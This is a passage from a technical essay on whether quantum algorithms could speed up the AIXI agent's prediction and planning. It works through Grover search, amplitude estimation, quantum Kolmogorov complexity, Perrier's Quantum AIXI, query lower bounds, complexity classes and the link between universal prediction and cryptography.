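$$\text{AIXI-Spd: }\;|O|^m|A|^m\,(nm)^4\,2^{nm}\qquad\qquad\text{AIXIq: }\;|O|^m|A|^m\,(nm)^6\,2^{2|O||A|(m-k)}$$

Here $n$ is the maximum number of bits in an action or observation, $m$ is the last cycle the agent considers, and $k$ is the current cycle. Catt and Hutter also use $k$ for a constant that controls reliability, which they set to 100.

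The factor $|O|^m|A|^m$ appears in both running times because a classical loop goes through the tree. Only the time spent at each leaf differs. Catt and Hutter conclude that AIXIq is exponentially faster in $n$, but with an exponential increase in $|O|$, $|A|$ and $m$. The next table gives the time per leaf for an agent in its first cycle, $k=1$.

| Observations | Actions | $n$ | $m$ | AIXI-Spd | AIXIq |
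|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 64 | 16,384 |
| 256 | 4 | 8 | 1 | $1.0\times10^6$ | $2.6\times10^5$ |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 10 | $2.8\times10^{18}$ | $10^{356}$ |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 10 | $10^{57}$ | $10^{35}$ |

In the running example (third row), AIXIq is slower by a factor of more than $10^{337}$ because its exponent contains the number of observations and actions, while the classical exponent contains only the number of bits needed to write them down. If $n$ is no larger than necessary and there are at least two actions and two observations, $|O||A|$ is greater than $2^n$. AIXIq is then always slower when the agent plans two or more cycles ahead.

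AIXIq does better in the last row because the encoding uses 16 bits for observations and actions that would each fit into one. The longer encoding's one benefit is that it lengthens the programs the speed prior considers, but a designer could set their length directly.

The large exponent comes from the permitted error $\varepsilon$ in each estimate. Catt and Hutter set it to $1/(nm\,2^{|O||A|(m-k)})$ to keep errors from accumulating over all combinations of actions and observations. But errors add up only in the averages, not in the maxima, and for a given policy the averages cover $|O|^m$ possible futures. With total rewards between 0 and 1, an error of $\eta/|O|^m$ at every leaf keeps the error at the root below $\eta$. For $\eta=0.1$, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-13}$ in the running example, compared with about $10^{-175}$ for Catt and Hutter's choice.

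For one-cycle plans, their $\varepsilon$ is too large instead. It is 1/8 in the second row of the table, but the 256 observations have an average probability of 1/256. AIXIq is faster there only because its estimates are too crude to be useful.

Even with the right choice of $\varepsilon$, AIXIq is not competitive. Reaching an error of $\eta/|O|^m$ takes on the order of $|O|^{2m}/\eta^2$ trials per leaf, or about $10^{26}$ in the running example, while the classical agent only has to run $2^{40}\approx10^{12}$ programs. With very few observations, there can be fewer trials than programs, but classical random sampling would then work about as well.

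Amplitude estimation would suit the tree better than AIXIq's repeated trials. If each leaf's weight has a relative error of at most 10%, the total for any fixed policy also has a relative error of at most 10%, because rewards here are never negative. Amplitude estimation needs about 70 million evaluations to reach that accuracy for an average leaf, which has a probability of about $2^{-40}$. This is some 16,000 times fewer than the number of programs.

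### Sharing program runs between futures

This comparison still assumes that the classical agent reruns every program at every leaf. It can instead run each program once for each of the $2^{20}$ action sequences, which takes $2^{60}$ runs for the whole tree with 40-bit programs. A quantum agent that makes 70 million evaluations at each of the $2^{60}$ leaves does 70 million times as much work.

The same applies to the running example with its 60-bit programs. Suppose a quantum computer could reduce the tree to $2^{50}$ leaf queries, with no constant-factor overhead, and needed about $2^{30}$ evaluations to find the total weight at each leaf. It would need about $2^{80}$ evaluations in total, which is also the number of runs a classical agent needs when it shares them between leaves. A cleverer quantum algorithm might share work as well, but combining the two square-root savings does not by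 itself beat this classical method.

A classical agent saves even more time if it has kept the list of about a million programs that fit a history with 40 bits of information. As it moves down the tree, it can run each program for one more cycle after each action and sort the programs by the percept they produce. Planning ten cycles ahead means running each program about 1.4 million times, for a million steps each time, which takes about 46 years at a billion steps a second. That is still too slow, even without counting the time needed to make the list.

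A sample of a thousand programs, which Grover search could supply in about 19 days, would shorten the planning to 16 days, but the plan would be reliable only for the next few cycles. If percepts are completely unpredictable, most branches contain at most one of the sampled programs after three cycles. After that, the planner treats that program's predictions as certain and chooses the actions that would be best if they were true, so it expects more reward than it is likely to get.

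## Hypotheses that are themselves quantum programs

The quantum algorithms for searching, summing and planning reduce the number of program runs, but each run still takes up to a million steps per cycle. This running time $t$ is the one factor that a quantum computer might reduce exponentially, and only for hypotheses whose own calculations have a fast quantum algorithm.

Suppose the agent can type in a large number and the environment replies with its prime factors. Any program that reproduces this behaviour for all numbers has to factor them. Shor's algorithm does this in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and researchers generally believe that no classical computer can do it that fast (Müller, 2007, *On the Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity of Classical Strings*). Quantum programs offer a similar speedup for environments whose percepts come from many interacting quantum particles, because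 the obvious classical simulation has to track exponentially many amplitudes.

To get the exponential saving, the agent needs hypotheses written in a language whose programs are instructions for a quantum computer. Running a slow classical program on a quantum computer does not make it fast. If the program simulates particles by updating a list of amplitudes, the quantum computer has to make the same updates one after another.

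### A world of forty particles

An environment might consist of 40 two-state particles, with a million basic operations performed on them in each cycle before it reports a measurement result. A quantum program can simulate each cycle with 40 qubits and a million steps. A classical program that lists the amplitudes has to update $2^{40}\approx1.1\times10^{12}$ numbers for each operation, or about $10^{18}$ steps per cycle.

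The table compares the two kinds of program at a billion steps a second. As in the earlier examples, it assumes that one cycle's worth of steps is enough for the whole history and that a single 60-bit program fits.

| Hypotheses | One run | Running all $2^{60}$ programs | Grover search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical programs | 35 years | $4\times10^{19}$ years | 59 billion years |
| Quantum programs | 1 millisecond | 36 million years | 20 days |

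The quantum language shortens every run by a factor of $2^{40}$, but both rows have $2^{60}$ programs, so Grover search needs 840 million rounds in both.

The estimate of 20 days also holds only if the measurement results are almost certain, as they would be if the particles were factoring a number. Quantum measurements usually have random results, so even the correct program would reproduce the history only some of the time. Each completely unpredictable percept multiplies the number of rounds by four, and after ten of them the search takes more than 50,000 years.

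### Without a time limit, the prior hardly changes

Replacing classical programs with quantum ones might also change which worlds count as simple. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and there are several ways to extend this definition to quantum states. In *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity* (2001), Berthiaume, van Dam and Laplante count the qubits in the shortest quantum input that makes a universal quantum machine produce the state with high accuracy. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and Bounded Quantum Memory* (2011) describes Paul Vitányi's definition, which allows only programs made of ordinary bits.

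The two measures can differ for quantum states. Gács proves in *Quantum Algorithmic Entropy* that some states of $n$ qubits have a complexity of nearly $2n$ under Vitányi's definition, whereas the other definition never gives much more than $n$. But AIXI's percepts are classical strings, and Müller proves that the shortest quantum and classical descriptions of such strings have the same length, up to a constant.

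One direction is easy because a quantum machine can run any classical program in reversible form. For the other, Müller describes a classical program that simulates the quantum machine on a fine grid of all possible inputs of up to $n$ qubits, for longer and longer times, and lists the classical strings that come out. Each string can then be identified by its position on the list, which fits into $n+1$ bits. The list is this short because a quantum operation cannot produce more perfectly distinguishable outputs than its input space has dimensions, and inputs of up to $n$ qubits span only $2^{n+1}-1$ dimensions. The simulation is extremely slow, but Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time. Epstein (2024), in *Two Simple Proofs of Müller's Theorem*, gives shorter proofs and concludes that quantum mechanics offers no benefit in compressing classical information.

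AIXI's prior adds up the weights of all programs that fit, so the length of the shortest one is not quite enough. Gács deals with the probabilities directly. He constructs a universal mixture of quantum states and compares it with the classical universal distribution over finite strings:

- A classical program can approximate, from below, the probability that the quantum mixture gives to each string. The classical universal distribution dominates everything that a program can approximate in this way, so it gives each string at least a fixed fraction of that probability.
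- The classical distribution is itself a special case of a quantum mixture, so the quantum mixture dominates it in the same sense.

The same reasoning applies to $M$. If a quantum machine runs on coin flips and prints ordinary bits, a classical program can approximate the probability of any output from below, and $M$ assigns that output at least a constant times that probability.

If a classical simulator of the quantum machine is 1,000 bits long, the guaranteed constant is only $2^{-1000}$. By Solomonoff's error bound, this adds at most about 350 to the total squared error over an infinite sequence. An agent with unlimited computation can tolerate that error. But if programs were limited to 60 bits, the simulator would be too long to include, and the choice of language would determine which worlds the agent can consider.

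### With a time limit, it can change a great deal

The speed prior halves a program's weight whenever its running time doubles. The classical simulation of the 40 particles takes $2^{40}$ times as long as the quantum program, so a speed prior defined on a classical machine gives the simulation about a trillionth of the weight that the quantum program would get on a quantum machine. The agent would need about 40 more bits of evidence to prefer the simulation to a faster but less accurate hypothesis. With 300 particles it would need 300 bits, so no fixed constant bounds the difference. A strict limit of a million steps would exclude the simulation.

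These figures assume that no much faster classical simulation exists, which nobody has proved in general. One does exist for some systems, such as those whose particles are only weakly entangled. Their joint state is close to a list of separate states, so a classical computer can describe it compactly.

A time-limited agent with quantum hypotheses can therefore differ from a classical one in its beliefs as well as its computing speed. Catt and Hutter instead use quantum algorithms to estimate a speed prior over classical programs, so the slow simulation keeps its low weight.

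### Perrier's Quantum AIXI

In Perrier's Quantum AIXI (QAIXI), the agent and its environment are two quantum registers that may be entangled. An action is either an operation that preserves superpositions or a measurement. A measurement changes the state of the environment and returns a classical result $k$, from which the agent obtains its observation and reward.

The agent's beliefs are a mixture over all quantum environments $Q$ that a quantum Turing machine can generate:

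$$\Xi_Q(a_{1:m})=\sum_Q 2^{-K_Q(Q)}\,\rho_E^Q(a_{1:m})$$

Here $K_Q(Q)$ is the length of the shortest program that approximates the environment, and $\rho_E^Q(a_{1:m})$ is the state that the environment would be in after the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The agent then chooses its action by a quantum version of the Bellman equation, the standard rule that the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

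$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb E_k\big[\,r_t(k)+\gamma\,V(\rho^{(t)}(k))\,\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\rho^{(t)}(k)$ is the joint state after result $k$. Because measuring changes the state, the agent has to evaluate each possible result from the state the measurement leaves behind. If all measurements are compatible, meaning none disturbs the others, QAIXI reduces to ordinary AIXI.

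Perrier calls QAIXI impractical to implement, even apart from the overhead of error correction. Its prior is as incomputable as AIXI's, and preparing the state for a single hypothesis can take an exponentially large circuit. The definition also assumes that changing the universal quantum machine changes $K_Q$ by at most a constant. Müller's thesis, *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and the Quantum Turing Machine* (2007), proves this for the complexity of quantum states, but Perrier's environments are sequences of operations.

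It is also an open question whether QAIXI's beliefs about the quantum state behind its percepts converge to the truth. Perrier states a bound on their expected divergence from the true state that shrinks as $1/t$ after $t$ cycles, but only sketches a proof. Perrier argues in the appendix that the expected divergence never exceeds its initial value, then divides the initial value by $t$ without dividing the other side of the inequality, which is invalid. Solomonoff's classical bound does cover the percepts themselves. If the environment's percept probabilities are computable, predictions based on $M$ converge to them along the actions the agent actually takes.

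Perrier also leaves open when QAIXI would have a computational advantage, and suggests boson sampling as a test case. In boson sampling, identical photons pass through a network of mirrors and beam splitters, and detectors record where they come out. Researchers believe classical computers cannot efficiently simulate this process. The agent would choose where the photons enter and receive the detector pattern as its percept.

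A quantum agent could imitate it, which would help with planning, since samples are enough to estimate an expected reward to within a fixed error. Learning is harder because the agent needs the probability of the exact patterns it has seen to weigh this hypothesis against others. With many photons, these probabilities are usually exponentially small, and estimating them involves the same factor of $1/\sqrt p$ as before.

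Perrier also mentions the Quantum Knowledge Seeking Agent of Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels (2022) in connection with tomography, which reconstructs an unknown quantum state from measurements. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge-seeking agents as Bayesian agents that get utility from learning about their environment instead of from an external reward. One version values a percept by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty. This suits tomography, where the agent has to decide which measurement would be most informative. Seeking knowledge instead of reward would not make AIXI easier to compute, because a knowledge-seeking agent that uses the universal mixture still has to sum over the same programs.

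### Can AIXI learn that the world is quantum?

Perrier claims that some quantum environments are beyond classical AIXI even with unlimited computation. The argument rests on Bell's theorem, which concerns measurements on entangled particles that are far apart. Suppose two detectors each receive one particle of an entangled pair and a random bit. The bit determines which measurement the detector makes, and the result is +1 or −1. The detectors win if their results differ when both bits are 1, or match when either bit is 0. If each result can depend only on the detector's own bit and on information shared beforehand, they win at most 75% of the time. With entangled particles, they can win about 85% of the time.

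According to Perrier, AIXI's prior contains only local environments, so it would give such results zero probability, and AIXI could neither predict nor achieve the higher rate.

AIXI's hypotheses include classical programs that reproduce the quantum statistics of a Bell test. Each hypothesis is a program that receives the agent's whole action, including the settings of both detectors, and returns the whole percept, including both results, so it can use Alice's setting to compute Bob's result. A short program can calculate the quantum probabilities from the two settings and use random bits from its input to pick the results. Like every other computable environment, it has a positive weight in $M$. Bell's theorem excludes only explanations in which each detector's result is independent of the distant setting.

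*Quantum-enhanced machine learning* (Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel, 2016) supports this. It proves that for any quantum agent and quantum environment that exchange only classical messages, there are a classical agent and environment that generate the same history.

AIXI would also learn the correlations fairly quickly. Each round of the game gives an average of about 0.046 bits of evidence favoring the quantum probabilities over the best local explanation. If the program for the quantum probabilities is 100 bits longer, AIXI would give it more weight than the local one after about 2,200 rounds. AIXI could then win 85% of the time by choosing the right measurements, because the entangled particles belong to the environment. A classical agent would be at a disadvantage only if its separated parts had to store and use entanglement, which doesn't apply to AIXI because it is a single agent with one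 history.

Perrier's argument from *contextuality* has a similar weakness. The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that one cannot assign results to all possible quantum measurements in advance if each result must stay the same whichever other measurements accompany it. AIXI's programs don't have to assign such results, because they receive the agent's action as input, and the action specifies which measurements the agent is making.

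### Deciding whether a goal is reachable

Quantum environments make one planning question harder in principle. *Quantum POMDPs* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) compares two planning problems in which the agent knows exactly how its world works. In the classical problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent has to infer which of finitely many states the world is in, as in the tiger problem. In the quantum version, the world is a quantum system, and each action is an operation that returns an observation and changes the system's state.

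For most purposes, the two are equally hard. For both, deciding whether some policy achieves at least a given value takes only polynomial memory if the horizon is polynomial in the problem's size. With an infinite horizon, this question is undecidable for both.

Barry and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum POMDP, whether an agent can reach a particular goal state with probability exactly 1 in a finite number of steps. The same problem is decidable for classical POMDPs, because it depends only on which states are possible at each point, not on their exact probabilities, and an algorithm can check all of the finitely many sets of possible states. In the quantum case, amplitudes can cancel, so whether a result is impossible may depend on their exact values after arbitrarily many steps. The proof relies on another undecidable problem: whether any finite sequence of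 results is impossible when a given quantum measurement is repeated.

Despite this, the finite versions of AIXI remain computable, because they plan a fixed number of cycles ahead and a classical computer can calculate all the relevant probabilities over that period to any desired precision. The undecidable question has no limit on the number of steps and requires certainty, so even a tiny chance of failure changes the answer.

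### Querying the environment in superposition

Some quantum learning agents need fewer interactions with their environment, which would be valuable to any agent that learns by trial and error. Dunjko and colleagues describe how this works in a simple case where the environment is deterministic, starts again after every $M$ actions and gives at most one reward each time:

1. The agent sends a superposition of all possible action sequences to the environment.
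2. The environment flips the sign of the amplitude of every sequence that earns the reward, and returns the actions to the agent.
3. The agent uses Grover's algorithm to amplify the rewarded sequences, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{|A|^M}$ attempts.
4. It performs the sequence it has found in the ordinary way to see the percepts, and continues learning from there.

If one of the roughly one million ten-action sequences in the running example is rewarded, the agent finds it in about 800 attempts, while trying them one by one takes half a million attempts on average. Saggio and colleagues tested a related agent in 2021. *A hybrid learning agent for episodic learning tasks with unknown target distance* (2024) describes this as a proof-of-principle experiment on a nanophotonic processor, a chip that computes with light. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) points out that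 the agent needed a quantum channel to its environment.

AIXI has no such channel. It performs one definite action and receives one definite percept, and most environments could not return a superposition anyway. A chess opponent who sees a move remembers it, which has the same effect as a measurement. Dunjko and colleagues note that environments generally store the agent's actions in this way, which prevents interference. Even in suitable cases, somebody has to build a special version of the environment that marks the rewarded sequences and keeps no other record. *A Survey on Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that building one is much more complicated than it might seem.

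If the agent and its environment exchange only classical messages, a classical agent can produce the same history as a quantum one. A quantum computer therefore cannot reduce the number of cycles AIXI needs to learn about its environment, only the computation in each cycle. To do this, the agent can still use superpositions of its hypotheses, because they run inside its own computer and can be run backwards.

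## Why a much larger speedup is unlikely

Except in environments that are themselves quantum computations, the methods described so far reduce the number of program runs to about its square root at best. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do far better if it only runs the programs and checks their output. Nobody has proved this for algorithms that also analyse the programs' code, but a fast one would contradict several conjectures that most computer scientists believe, including those behind modern encryption.

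### Why search needs about √N queries

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that every quantum search of $N$ items needs on the order of $\sqrt N$ queries. Zalka gives a short version of the argument in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*. He compares two runs of the same algorithm, one in which no program matches and one in which only program $y$ matches. An algorithm that can find $y$ must end the two runs in clearly different states.

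Only queries about $y$ can cause a difference, because the answers for all other programs are the same in both runs. Let $a_{i,y}^2$ be the probability that a measurement just before query $i$ would find the algorithm asking about $y$. Changing the answer for $y$ moves the state by a distance of at most $2a_{i,y}$, and the operations between queries leave the distance between two states unchanged. After $T$ queries, the distance $d_y$ between the two final states therefore satisfies

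$$d_y\le2\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i,y},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad d_y^2\le4T\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i,y}^2$$

The second inequality holds because the square of a sum of $T$ numbers is at most $T$ times the sum of their squares.

The algorithm has to work wherever the match is, so the next step adds up $d_y^2$ over all $N$ programs. The probabilities $a_{i,y}^2$ for a single query add up to at most 1, which gives

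$$\sum_y d_y^2\le4T^2$$

Zalka shows that for any algorithm that always finds the match, this sum is at least $2N-2\sqrt N$, so $T$ is at least about $\sqrt{N/2}$. For $2^{60}$ programs, that is 759 million queries, while Grover search takes 843 million. Zalka then tightens the argument to show that, for any number of queries up to about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt N$, no algorithm has a higher chance of success than Grover's.

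Any of the programs could be the match, so the algorithm has to spread its amplitude over all of them. With $2^{60}$ programs, the average $d_y^2$ after a million queries is at most $3.5\times10^{-6}$, so the match has hardly affected the state. With the same number of queries, Grover search would find the match with a probability of about $3.5\times10^{-6}$, and a classical search with a probability of about $10^{-12}$.

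The proof counts only the queries and allows any operations between them, and it covers algorithms that make measurements along the way. Zalka also proves that several quantum computers searching together cannot do better than dividing the list between them, even if they share entanglement.

The limit still applies when we ask only for a prediction. Suppose exactly one program matches the weather record, and it forecasts either sun or rain. After too few queries, the quantum computer's state in either case is close to the state it would have if no program matched. The two states are therefore close to each other, and no measurement can reliably tell which forecast is right.

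### Limits on counting and planning

Counting the matching programs exactly is harder than searching for one. Beals, Buhrman and colleagues prove this in *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* by writing the algorithm's probabilities as polynomials. Let $x_p$ be 1 if program $p$ matches and 0 otherwise. Before the first query, the amplitudes do not depend on these values. Each query can multiply an amplitude by $x_p$ or $1-x_p$, and the operations between queries only add amplitudes with fixed weights, so after $T$ queries every amplitude is a polynomial of degree at most $T$ in the values $x_p$. Probabilities are squared amplitudes, so their degree is at most $2T$.

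Suppose an algorithm decides whether the number of matches is odd. Averaging its probability of answering "odd" over all arrangements of $s$ matches gives a polynomial in $s$ alone, still of degree at most $2T$. This polynomial must be below 1/2 for even $s$ and above 1/2 for odd $s$, so it crosses 1/2 at least $N$ times as $s$ goes from 0 to $N$. Its degree must therefore be at least $N$, so $T\ge N/2$. An exact count would reveal whether the number is odd, so counting also needs at least $N/2$ queries in the worst case, or $2^{59}$ for 60-bit programs.

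Beals and colleagues also proved a limit on the speedup for any yes-or-no question that depends only on the number of matches, such as whether at least a thousand programs fit. If a quantum algorithm can answer the question with $T$ queries, a classical one can answer it with on the order of $T^2$. This limit applies to AIXI when every program is written out to the full 60 bits, because the weight of a history in its mixture then depends only on the number of matches. The exponential speedup of the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm requires a guarantee that only certain lists of answers can occur.

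AIXI usually needs only an approximate count, which falls outside that result. Nayak and Wu, in *The quantum query complexity of approximating the median and related statistics*, cover this case. When matches are rare but not too few, an estimate with relative error $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of

$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac Ns}$$

queries. Amplitude estimation already achieves this, apart from a constant factor, so no black-box method can avoid its exponential growth with the information in the history.

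The same results apply to the planning tree. Suppose that in the running example only one of the four actions in each cycle can lead to any reward, all percepts are equally likely, and the total reward is always 0 or 1. The value of the tree is then the fraction of $16^{10}=2^{40}$ leaves that have reward 1. The exact value determines whether the number of such leaves is odd, so computing it takes at least $2^{39}$ queries. Approximating it can take far fewer. For an average with error $\varepsilon$, Nayak and Wu prove a lower bound on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries, which does not grow with the size of the tree.

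### Programs are not black boxes

AIXI has the code of every program it considers, so it could do more than run them. Suppose the universal machine reads a program's bits only as it needs them and prints a wrong percept after reading the first ten. One run then rules out all $2^{50}$ of the 60-bit programs that begin with those ten bits. An algorithm might also recognise from the code that a program is stuck in a loop or that two programs always print the same thing.

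Bennett and colleagues emphasise that their lower bound doesn't rule out fast quantum algorithms for problems whose details are available. Zalka, who also proved a lower bound, remarks that analysing how a function works will often make it possible to find the right input quickly.

The number of queries can be a poor measure of running time, as factoring shows. Beals and colleagues point out that if a black box holds the digits of a number, any algorithm can read them all with one query per digit. The hard part is then factoring the number, which takes no further queries, and Shor's algorithm does this much faster than the best known classical method.

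The lower bounds show that a much faster algorithm would have to use interference to exploit some pattern in the code, as Shor's algorithm does with a repeating pattern in the powers of a number. The pattern would have to be present in programs of every kind, because AIXI's mixture includes them all.

Even for simpler problems, nobody has found such a pattern. One such problem is to determine whether any input makes a circuit of logic gates output 1. According to Beals and colleagues, no known algorithm solves this problem much faster than one that only tries inputs. They add that proving no better algorithm exists would be difficult, because the proof would settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

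### AIXI's tasks as complexity classes

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a classical computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Here the input is the history, and the length bound $l$, the time bound $t$ and the horizon may grow polynomially with its size. AIXI's tasks seem to belong to harder classes.

| Class | Problems | Example from AIXI |
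|---|---|---|
| NP | Questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution | Does any program of at most $l$ bits print this history within $t$ steps? |
| #P | Counting the solutions to an NP problem | How many such programs are there? |
| PP | Whether more than half of a computer's possible random choices lead to "yes" | Do more of these programs continue with 1 than with 0? |
| PSPACE | Questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can a plan for many cycles earn at least a given expected reward? |

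PP contains both NP and BQP, the class of yes-or-no questions that a quantum computer can answer in polynomial time with small error. BQP lies in PP because a quantum amplitude is a sum of positive and negative contributions from many computational paths, and a PP algorithm can compare the positive and negative totals. PSPACE contains all three classes.

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Hardness results are conditional, because nobody has proved that even PSPACE is larger than P. Bennett and colleagues note that a proof that BQP is larger than its classical counterpart would also prove that PSPACE is larger than P.

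Most researchers expect that BQP does not contain NP. *Theory of quantum computation* gives two reasons. Grover search is optimal for unstructured search, and many believe that NP-complete problems are essentially unstructured searches. The second reason is weaker because it assumes that structure nobody has found does not exist. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* adds that a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems isn't known to imply P = NP or any other unlikely result about classical computers.

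### Catt and Hutter's conjecture

Catt and Hutter argue that computing their shortened speed prior belongs to #P, because a computer can quickly check whether a given program prints a string. This argument holds only if the phases stop early enough to keep every program's running time polynomial. They conjecture that the problem is also #P-hard, but have not been able to prove it.

The obvious approach starts with a logical formula $F$ whose variables can be true or false. Counting the assignments that make such a formula true is #P-complete. For each assignment, we can write a program that contains $F$ and the assignment, checks whether the assignment makes $F$ true, and prints a string $x$ only if it does. The number of these programs that print $x$ equals the number of satisfying assignments, so counting all programs that print $x$ might reveal that number.

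But the speed prior counts every program that prints $x$. For every assignment, including those that make $F$ false, there is a program that contains the assignment, skips the check and prints $x$ anyway. To recover the number of satisfying assignments, we would have to know exactly how many other programs print $x$ and subtract that number.

A universal machine designed for the purpose can avoid this. Suppose ordinary programs have an even number of bits, which makes each at most a bit or two longer. Only programs that check an assignment and then print the formula, followed by zeros to make up the required length, have an odd number. For an odd-length string of this form, the programs that print it correspond exactly to the formula's satisfying assignments. The conjecture is therefore true for this machine, but this does not settle it for more natural ones.

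Even a proof for every machine would concern only the exact value of the speed prior, and an approximation is usually enough for AIXI. A randomised classical computer that could solve NP problems instantly could estimate any count in #P to within a small relative error, so approximate counting is not much harder than NP. It is also at least as hard, since such an estimate distinguishes no solutions from one. Fast approximate counting on a quantum computer would therefore put NP inside BQP. Catt and Hutter draw the same conclusion, but the reason they give is the converse, that an NP solver is enough for approximate counting.

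#### Two corrections about BQP

Catt and Hutter also state that BQP lies inside NP, which nobody has proved. Some evidence against it comes from problems in which algorithms can use an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions in a single step. *Oracle Separation between Noisy Quantum Polynomial Time and the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) describes an example by Berthiaume and Brassard that uses the Deutsch–Jozsa problem. In this problem, two inputs with different values prove that a function on 60-bit inputs is not constant, but proving that it is constant requires the values for more than half of all inputs. A quantum computer can decide whether the function is constant with one query, but there is no short proof that it is constant that a classical computer could check.

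A randomised classical computer can also solve this problem quickly with a small chance of error. Raz and Tal (2018) found stronger evidence in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH* by constructing an oracle for which BQP is not contained in the polynomial hierarchy, a class that extends NP by allowing a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". In their problem, a quantum algorithm can use one query to distinguish a certain pattern from random data noticeably better than chance. Circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size, the counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy, have almost no advantage over guessing.

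Catt and Hutter needed the claim only to show that #P problems are at least as hard as those in BQP, which follows from BQP being contained in PP.

They also say that if their speed prior is #P-complete, a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse, meaning that additional alternations would add nothing. A polynomial-time classical algorithm would cause this collapse, but nobody has shown that a quantum one would. *The Acrobatics of BQP* (2021) constructs an oracle for which quantum computers can solve all #P problems and the hierarchy still doesn't collapse, so a proof of the claim would need methods that don't work in the presence of every oracle. According to *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, the known consequence of such a quantum algorithm is the collapse of a different hierarchy, the counting hierarchy. Researchers consider that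 unlikely too, so the corrected argument still counts against a fast quantum algorithm.

### If discarding failed runs were free

*Postselection* is the power to discard every run in which a certain event does not happen, without spending any time on those runs. With it, an agent could easily make universal predictions, even on a classical computer. The agent would pick a random program, discard the run unless the program reproduces the history, and read the next percept. A few hundred of the remaining runs would give good estimates of the probabilities, however improbable the history.

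Aaronson's *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* defines PostBQP as the class of problems that a quantum computer could solve in polynomial time with postselection, and proves that it equals PP. It makes no difference whether the computer discards runs after each percept or only at the end. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) explains that the computer can record each result in an extra qubit and postselect on all of them at once.

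Real quantum computers need about $1/\sqrt p$ rounds of amplitude amplification to make an event of probability $p$ likely, while a computer that could postselect on the event would need only one run. If quantum computers could simulate postselection in polynomial time, BQP would equal PP.

There is no obvious way to get a much larger speedup unless quantum mechanics were different. In his thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, Aaronson considers a rule that makes the probability of a result proportional to some power of the amplitude other than the square. A quantum computer could simulate postselection if it followed this rule, or if it could perform linear operations that don't preserve total probability.

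### Planning and learning in the worst case

AIXI's planning tree resembles what Christos Papadimitriou called games against nature, in which a player's choices alternate with random events. In 1985 he proved that deciding whether the player can win with probability greater than one half is PSPACE-complete. In 1987 he and John Tsitsiklis showed that planning over a limited number of steps is also PSPACE-complete for an agent that cannot fully observe its environment. A polynomial-time quantum algorithm for either problem would put all of PSPACE, including NP and PP, inside BQP.

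In both problems, the planner starts with a compact description of the game, while AIXI has to infer how its environment works. But an environment could provide the rules of each new game and then follow them. After enough games, AIXI would expect the next set of rules to be accurate, and it would have to solve the game to choose well. This suggests that learning does not make planning any easier, though it doesn't prove that approximating AIXI is PSPACE-hard, because AIXI's mixture still gives some weight to other explanations.

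Finding a suitable program is also hard in the worst case. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard to determine whether a short, fast program produces the right output for every input in a given set of examples. The proof uses a randomised reduction, which translates other NP problems into this one using random choices. If BQP does not contain NP, no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves this task in every case.

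AIXI's history resembles such a list of examples, with actions as inputs and percepts as outputs. But AIXI's programs process the history in order, so they can ignore the actions and print a prepared list of percepts. In Hirahara's problem, a program gets one input at a time, without its position in the list. His theorem therefore does not directly cover the search for the shortest program that fits AIXI's history.

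### A predictor that could break ciphers

Worst-case results can hold even if hard cases almost never occur. Cryptography is a good test of whether hard cases are common, because ciphers are designed to be hard to break for almost every key.

Suppose an environment picks a random 256-bit key and uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, to generate an endless stream of bits, called a *keystream*. The keystream looks random to anyone without the key, but a short, fast program can generate all of it, because the program only has to contain the cipher's code and the key.

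If the code takes 5,000 bits, the program has 5,256 bits. By Solomonoff's bound, the total squared error of the universal prior's predictions is at most about 1,820. Guessing blindly has a squared error of 1/4 per bit, so the bound equals the error from guessing about 7,300 bits, or less than a kilobyte. An ideal predictor would soon predict almost every further bit correctly.

An algorithm that approximated these predictions quickly would break the cipher. Using the speed prior would not change this, because AES is fast and its program keeps most of its weight. Searching for the key with Grover's algorithm takes about $2.7\times10^{38}$ rounds (roughly $2^{128}$), which would take about $8\times10^{21}$ years at a billion rounds a second.

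The difference also matters for an agent that acts. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, AIXI would soon earn almost 1 per cycle, while any agent that could not break the cipher would earn about 0.5.

Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but cryptographers have failed to break it despite decades of trying. Quantum computers threaten other systems, such as RSA, which Shor's factoring algorithm would break, but no known quantum attack on AES is nearly as effective.

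#### Universal extrapolation

The AES example reflects a general connection between prediction and cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert for a typical input. Most cryptography depends on such functions, and any one of them is enough to build a generator whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits.

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that a fast algorithm can perform *universal extrapolation* for typical strings if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation means predicting how a string continues when an unknown efficient process generated it. Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima extended this work in 2023. If one-way functions don't exist, their methods give efficient learning algorithms based on Solomonoff's theory, including for sources that change over time.

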